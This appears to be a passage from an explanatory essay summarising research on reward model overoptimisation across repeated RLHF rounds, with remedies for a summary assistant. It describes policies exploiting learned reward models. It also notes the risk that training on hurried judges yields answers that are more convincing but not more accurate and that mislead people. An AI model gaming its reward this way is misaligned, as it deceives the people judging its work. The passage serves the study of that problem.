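*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and simulated labels. In the first round, policies that moved far from the starting model ended up worse than that model. By the fourth, even policies that moved far from it stayed better than it. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

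Wolf and colleagues got the best results when, in each round, they trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the original starting model. When they continued from the previous policy instead, badly overoptimised policies were hard to recover. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining their data, although the gap was smaller with larger reward models.

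Of the four remedies, repeated rounds have the best evidence, particularly if teachers label the highest-scoring outputs as well as typical ones. But more rounds with the same hurried judges could make the policy more convincing without making it more accurate. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actually being correct instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. For the summary assistant, that means paying some teachers to check the figures against the original document, even if the budget then covers fewer comparisons.
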